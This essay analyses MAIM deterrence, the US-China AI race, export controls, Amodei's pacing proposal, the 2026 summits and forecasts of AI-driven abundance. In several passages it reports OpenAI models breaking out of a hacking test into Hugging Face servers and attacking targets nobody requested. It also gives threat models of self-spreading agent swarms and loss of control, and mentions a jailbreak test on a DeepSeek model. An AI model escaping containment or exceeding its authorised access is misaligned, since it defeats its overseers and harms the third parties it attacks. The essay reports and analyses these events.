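Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They conclude that AI clearly lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether a counterattack would work, and whether states could keep control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja consider parts of this test unfair, because sabotage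 comes first and so does not have to survive a first strike, and because it can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. This answers the objections about retaliation and attribution, but not those about visibility and red lines, because a state that intends to act early has to know when to act.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The fear of domination behind MAIM is strongest if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks thinks it might do this by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by designing a good missile defence.

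Fearon's doubts about this start with the difficulty of a disarming strike. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, and could never rehearse the attack. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one in five chance of losing at least one city.

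In practice, the chances would not be independent, because one cyberattack on a command network might disable every weapon at once. To prevent this, Fearon proposes cutting such networks off from outside connections and giving crews printed tables of random codes. He adds that a cyberattack on communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

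Fearon thinks missile defence is even less promising. A defender would face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and an enemy could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move them into large lakes such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent the software.

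Hendrycks replies that this kind of scepticism amounts to a bet against any destabilising breakthrough. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody knows what a superintelligence might invent. Fearon objects that if one may assume any ability that physics allows, no policy makes sense, including racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His argument seems convincing for a state with a large, well-hidden arsenal and enough time to adapt it, but less so for a state whose rival turns laboratory research into working weapons faster than it can build new submarines.

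If Fearon is right, the United States and China could live with a rival's superintelligence much as North Korea lives with American military power, and they would have less reason to sabotage it. They could still fear a loss of control over it, which is the other half of the case for MAIM. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own.

Leaders could also believe a disarming strike was possible when it wasn't. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, whatever the technology can actually do. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon expects states to respond to a weakened deterrent with more weapons and riskier arrangements for controlling them.

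### Whether states could see a bid coming

Satellite photos can show a missile silo, but they can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting chips and buildings misses advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them.

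A state that misses a rival's bid for superintelligence may lose its chance to stop it, and a state that mistakes a harmless project for a bid may attack it. For example, it might misread China's stockpiling of chips for a national cloud service. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence, and foreign analysts judge each project correctly nine times in ten. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

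Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and fear surprises even without MAIM, and they expect their proposed transparency measures to help. Their point is fair for any race, but a policy that makes sabotage legitimate also makes each false alarm more likely to end in an attack, so MAIM needs good intelligence more than an ordinary rivalry does. Spying for MAIM is also hard to tell apart from spying to steal the rival's technology, as the AI Frontiers article points out.

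Sarah Kreps, whose collection includes Fearon's chapter, concludes from the same problem that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far a rival has got. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period if governments could observe it through published test results or the amount of compute in use. AGI could then help prevent wars by simulating how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Governments could keep separate systems but would need common methods for testing and comparing them.

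Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives within a decade, as many now expect, the ambiguous period will be short even if states don't hurry. Her argument also depends on states being both fast and open, but a state in a hurry has more to hide. Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if others did so.

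### Where the red line would lie

A missile launch is a single event, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem: if the United States never takes a step large enough to justify an attack, China may never find the right moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research, but assistance can turn into automation gradually. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this change is under way, but METR had access to internal data, and a foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

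Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the American power grid. But an attack that causes a blackout is obviously hostile, whereas companies routinely train better models every few months, so they would learn much less from a vague warning about which training to avoid.

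MAIM works best if AI progresses fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Mazarr expects even slower and more uneven progress, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and lagging in others. He sees no obvious moment for an attack, but also less need for one, because no single advance would give a country absolute power.

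### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

A missile that destroys a data centre does not destroy the algorithms, because developers can keep copies of their code and model weights elsewhere. They can then rebuild the facility or move the work to another one. Wildeford and Delaney add that future projects might spread training over many sites or put it underground. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

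For the near future, Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to expect longer delays. The largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that produce too much heat to hide easily underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A saboteur might need to hit only the few data centres able to run automated research on a large scale. The saboteur's advantage will probably shrink. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better hardware and algorithms will make any such deterrence temporary, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want MAIM to last only until states can agree on a system they can verify.

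Delaying a project may protect the rival without deterring the state that is racing. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a state that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, a determined state might pursue the project anyway, because failing would leave it little worse off than never starting. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, threatens an attacker with losses far greater than anything it could gain.

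Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it carried on despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know that it was hostile and could consider harsher measures. That makes MAIM a stronger deterrent, but only by adding the threat of a wider conflict.

### Whether sabotage would start a war

The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would be a bluff. They also wrote in 2025 that the world regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable.

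That taboo is weaker now. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that Iran also published a list of targets that included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia sites, and argued that civilian ownership did not protect them. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and it hit buildings in a third country that has no nuclear weapons. China would take a much greater risk by attacking a data centre on American soil in peacetime.

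Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think that gradual escalation and constant communication would make war less likely than in an unregulated race. *Against racing to AGI* also finds that a race raises the risk of escalation, but it counts that risk as a substantial drawback of deterrence too.

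In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in deterrence, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and although he considers each step more likely than not, together they imply only about a 25 percent chance that all three will happen.

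Mazarr would replace MAIM with Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI development and protect their societies against attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI without restricting progress. The practical disagreement is over data centres, which Mazarr wants to disperse and fortify so that nobody is tempted to strike first. MAIM requires them to stay vulnerable, and fortifying them would make it harder to stop a project that was about to go out of control.

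### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

As with nuclear weapons, rivals in AI can share an interest in restraint even when they distrust each other. Fearon thinks the United States and China might cooperate to keep AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, as the superpowers once cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cold War theorists also thought hard about misperception, limited war and crises that escalate by accident. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends their work to anyone concerned with AI, provided readers keep the differences between the technologies in mind.

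Private companies develop the leading AI systems, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. A threat against a government therefore reached the people who decided whether to build and use nuclear weapons. A Chinese threat against the US government over AI would work only if that government could restrain several competing companies. Kreps adds that a company pursuing its own goals could set off a crisis that no government wanted.

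AI's civilian uses are also hard to separate from its military ones. A nuclear warhead has no civilian purpose, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model might also run customer service for banks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not check it without seeing military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware.

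Nuclear weapons also don't act on their own, so a state can keep them for decades and hope never to use them. A superintelligent system might act without orders, which is why, under MAIM, states try to prevent each other from building one at all.

Finally, AI models are easy to copy. A state that cannot destroy a rival's model might steal it instead. One comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Nuclear history is only partly similar. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, whereas the chips needed to run a stolen AI model have thousands of ordinary commercial uses.

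## How far the United States and China are racing

In the arms-race scenario, the United States and China are already racing towards superintelligence, and their governments lead the effort. The two countries do compete over AI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to build superintelligence, and in both countries companies build the leading systems.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. In the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, the American government paid for the work, owned the results and decided who could know about them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) counts the commission's recommendation among growing calls for the government to do more to protect AI research. It also warns that China has almost certainly penetrated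 every leading American laboratory. If so, a crash programme would also speed up China's AI development unless security improved first.

No government project has replaced the private laboratories since then. The US government has taken part in the race most directly by limiting what China can buy.

### Export controls and the compute gap

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but its policy wavered in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that the United States had eased controls on some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, while keeping strict limits on the best ones. China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November.

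On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips, and he thought those companies were probably many years behind.

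Chinese commentators expect further restrictions will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency, Asia Times reported before a second summit in September. Weak demand for H200s gives this view some support, since China was passing up chips it could legally have bought. The policy paper *2028* (Anthropic, May 2026) counters that Beijing launched its big chip-industry programmes years before the controls began. China still has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

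Estimates of the gap in computing power vary because they measure different things. The United States had five times as much computing power in large clusters as China in May 2025, according to the shares Segal reported. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That forecast compares the yearly output of two companies, so it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese laboratories already own, smuggle in or rent. Another estimate in Anthropic's paper is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its controls.

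The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than one would expect from these figures. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and admits that such estimates are uncertain. If both countries tripled their compute every year and compute alone determined model quality, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute would be log 5 / log 3, or about 1.5 years, behind. A country with an eleventh would be 2.2 years behind. Chinese laboratories seem to be less far behind than that.

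Anthropic acknowledges the talent of Chinese laboratories but attributes their progress mainly to evasion of American restrictions. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese laboratories also practise distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. According to Anthropic, they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Trump's science adviser also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

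Chinese engineers may also get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek appeared to do with R1. Stricter enforcement would widen the gap between the two countries if smuggling and distillation have narrowed it, but would do less if better engineering has. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. That is plausible, and it will matter more if AI systems do more of the research. But Anthropic does not estimate how much smuggling and distillation have narrowed the gap.

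### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Both of Anthropic's scenarios depend on choices the US government makes. In the first, it closes the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and encourages democracies to adopt AI faster. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell theirs to a small group of autocracies.

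In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind American ones, and China benefits more from them by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers gain access to more foreign infrastructure. Customers around the world, especially in poorer countries, choose cheap Chinese models and data centres.

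Anthropic wants the longer lead partly because it expects the leading countries to set the rules for AI. It also thinks a close race would be less safe, because companies under pressure would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The "Racing to the precipice" model also implies that close races are less safe. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

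In the first scenario, Beijing puts more money into chips but otherwise accepts a growing American lead in a technology that, in Anthropic's own view, could alter the balance of power among nations. But a government that saw such a lead coming might restrict mineral exports, put pressure on Taiwan or sabotage American data centres, as the MAIM proposal assumes it would. A lead of 12 to 24 months might make China more dangerous, even if it also made American developers more careful.

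Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to AI models, and its proposals would deprive Chinese competitors of compute, punish them for copying its models and have the American government promote American AI abroad. It does not sell chips to China, so the cost of export controls falls mostly on companies such as Nvidia. This does not make its forecasts wrong, but independent support is most needed for the claims that the controls work and that the time to act is short.

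Critics of racing have a different objection, that such talk feeds the race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and this applies directly to Anthropic's paper, which calls for a lead over China. Matthews (2026), writing about a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu in *China is threatening America in the AI race*, warned more generally against encouraging Beijing to see an existential struggle between the two countries. Anthropic's paper could encourage that view. It rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line, yet describes the contest as "in large part a race for compute".

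*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) asks whether the United States and China can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. The Chinese state owns the magazine and would benefit if Washington relaxed its controls, so the magazine has a reason to dislike the metaphor. Anthropic can point out that the Chinese government has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help them overtake the American armed forces. The critics' case is strongest if China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first, because American policies meant to win a race could then lead China to start racing.

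### What China wants from AI

Official Chinese writing on AI is mostly about using it. *As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (Yang, 2026), an article in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, describes AI as a new tool of production rather than a second kind of mind. The advantages it lists for China are the world's largest electricity industry, factories in every industrial category, and millions of manufacturing firms in which to try AI out. The main weakness is dependence on foreign chips for training the best models. Yang also thinks that worldwide competition is moving from the size of models towards practical use, where China is strong. This view suits a country that is short of chips, but it may still be correct.

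President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day. *Let AI, This Thousand-Li Horse, Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, connects the speed with home-grown technology and the "AI+" programme, which spreads AI through manufacturing and services. The translator's introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts American companies' costly bet on superintelligence with Chinese leaders' apparent preference, so far, for particular uses of AI.

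Beijing still cares who leads in AI, though a state can want very much to lead without having superintelligence as its goal. In *Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and the Competitive Landscape*, an article in *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) writes that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

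Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice about an NBC News article, says Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence challenges the view that China cares only about applications. Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To Thibodeau, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The difference may not matter much in practice, because accounts of an intelligence explosion usually begin with AI that trains its own successors, whatever its developers intended.

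The strongest sign that Chinese officials also think about superintelligence is an article that the journal *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026, the day of the new American chip restrictions. It warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Thibodeau quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as calling it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article's meaning is disputed, because the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

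The article does not call for slowing down, and neither do the Chinese texts published around it. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of material about the test. *Who Will Take the Blame for a Possible Loss of Control over AI?* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and concluded that countries should speed up the governance of AI and on no account refuse to develop it. *Speeding Up a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development* (Zhang, 2026), published in *People's Daily* on 1 December, asked for audits, emergency drills and human backup for high-risk systems, but not for slower progress.

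Public articles cannot rule out a secret programme to build superintelligence, but it would need many advanced chips, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories already complain that they have too few. On the public evidence, China is racing to build and use strong AI, and some of its companies are working on self-improvement, but the state has not announced superintelligence as a goal. There is stronger evidence that the United States is racing for superintelligence, because several leading American companies openly pursue it and Trump calls it the prize, although his official definition of superintelligence covers nearly all AI.

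### Who builds the systems and who steers them

American companies decide what to train, raise most of the money and own the models. The government can influence them by buying their products, controlling their exports or punishing them. Its dispute with Anthropic shows the extent of that influence.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the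 other by two votes to one.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority in the second ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer shapes how its models behave and can change them in later versions. That reasoning gives the Pentagon strong leverage in negotiations over military use. But it doesn't let the Pentagon direct Anthropic's research, and a government in charge of a race for superintelligence would hardly want to push away one of its best developers.

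The Chinese state has more ways to steer its companies. Anthropic says that the Communist Party controls Chinese laboratories and that the armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Yang expects the state to concentrate resources on long, risky basic research. But the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website gives the market the "decisive" role in allocating resources, and the companies have their own commercial plans. If Alibaba and ByteDance do train their best models in foreign data centres, part of China's most advanced work takes place abroad.

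The second claim of the arms-race scenario is therefore only partly true. Governments provide money and markets and impose restrictions, but companies set much of the pace and would keep competing even if the two governments made peace. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would slow the race only if each government made its companies comply.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown that begins with AI companies. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

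When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei believed that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two developments have since changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks AI began to speed up its own development around the summer of 2026, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

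His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

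Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. The first step is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Evaluators working inside an AI company could find out whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, but the limits on speed come only in the second step. Amodei says some forms of coordination in that step are legally difficult and will need government support. A likely reason is competition law, which usually treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel.

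OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with the proposal, a rare case of agreement among the three. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) called the phrase "pace the frontier" "incredibly hollow". That criticism seems unfair to the proposal's first step, which is specific, but fair to the endorsements. Altman and Musk give up little by agreeing in principle until somebody proposes a limit that would delay one of their models.

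China and Silicon Valley agree more about the risks of AI than about how to respond to them. China rejected Silicon Valley's warnings as fearmongering. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay the same weekend about six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. China was also preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

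China's refusal makes sense given its position. Amodei promises that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and four months earlier his company had asked Washington to extend that lead to as much as two years. A Chinese official could read the two documents as asking China to slow down while it is behind and to stay behind. In the game that Roussel and colleagues analysed, the trailing state needed a much greater fear of catastrophe than the leader did to pause alone.

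### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators later attributed Washington's interest in such talks to a fear of losing its lead after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

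At the September summit, the United States and China named their talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

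In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks together and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) compares their positions and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. But Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

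| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | The two leaders agreed in May to hold talks | Meetings are easy to confirm, but not whether officials are candid in them |
| Incident channel | A direct channel for "SI incidents" | Confirmed in September | No published rule on which incidents to report |
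| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | A general call by Xi for human control | None announced |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Trump | No specific mechanism | None announced |

The incident channel is the most concrete of these commitments. If the escaped OpenAI models had entered a Chinese company's servers in July, Washington might have been able to use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. No published rule requires a government to disclose an embarrassing accident.

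The military commitment is vague even in Bessent's words. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and let AI systems choose every target. Checking the first, stricter version would require inspecting the software inside weapons and command systems, which puts it in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control.

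None of the four commitments limits how fast either country may train more capable models. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments have so far tried to make accidents and crises less likely to end in war, while leaving the pace of development to competition. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

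## How superintelligence could produce abundance

American and Chinese leaders disagree about how to manage the risks of AI, but both governments want its benefits. In the abundance scenario, those benefits would be large enough to end most disease and poverty. Machines would take over much of production, so the economy could produce far more without more people. They would also invent better drugs, materials and sources of energy. How far output could rise depends mostly on which tasks machines still could not do.

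### What the optimists promise and by when

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most detailed version of the optimistic case. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "powerful AI", and it is close to superintelligence in the strict sense. He expects biology and medicine to advance as much in the 5 to 10 years after its arrival as human scientists would otherwise manage in 50 to 100 years. He thinks this progress would likely prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

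OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that AI would find new insights in 2026 and that robots would perhaps do real-world tasks in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, with the cost of intelligence falling close to the cost of the electricity used to produce it.

Mark Zuckerberg is more concerned with who gets to use the technology. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he writes that people will have superintelligence "in the next few years" and that everyone will have a personal agent working for them around the clock. He thinks superintelligence will contribute more through invention than automation. He and his wife once hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases by the end of the century, and he now expects this to be possible much sooner.

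In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years.

| Who | Promise | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |
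| Amodei, 2026 | Cures for most major diseases | Between about 2031 and 2036 |
| Altman | AI that finds new insights | 2026 |
| Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | Perhaps 2027 |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy | The 2030s |
| Meta | Superintelligence for everyone | "The next few years" |
| Meta | Cure or prevention of all diseases | Well before 2100 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress | Less than a decade after AI matches human research, probably by 2045 |

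Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg all run companies that need investors to believe in a future like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who don't run companies like these, spend most of their paper on the dangers of such rapid change.

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease. His "dream scenario" is 20 percent annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, income would rise from the $2,000 he gives for the region to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, and population growth would mean taking longer to reach it.

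### Why biology might speed up tenfold

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that cleverer scientists could have found the technique much earlier. He also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once.

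The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. Biologists have overlooked many odd facts about bacteria, and most would have led nowhere. An AI system would have to work out which ones were worth testing, and some of that work would be done in a laboratory.

Amodei accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws slow things down, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He thinks AI would find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He therefore expects at least a tenfold speed-up in biology and is open to a much larger one over 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the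 first attempt.

Some of his medical forecasts would require AI to deliver more than a century of ordinary progress. He points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in a century, and the 95 percent reduction he forecasts would take 148 years.

The forecast for lifespans has a different weakness, which is that the treatments would take decades to test. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died. Doubling it again would require drugs that slow ageing, and a trial would have to wait to see whether people who took them lived longer. Amodei suggests finding reliable biological markers of ageing that would show within months or years whether a drug works. But scientists would first need to establish that people whose markers improve live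 longer.

### From more researchers to a century of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. AI's contribution is tiny at first, but once it equals the human contribution, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI's.

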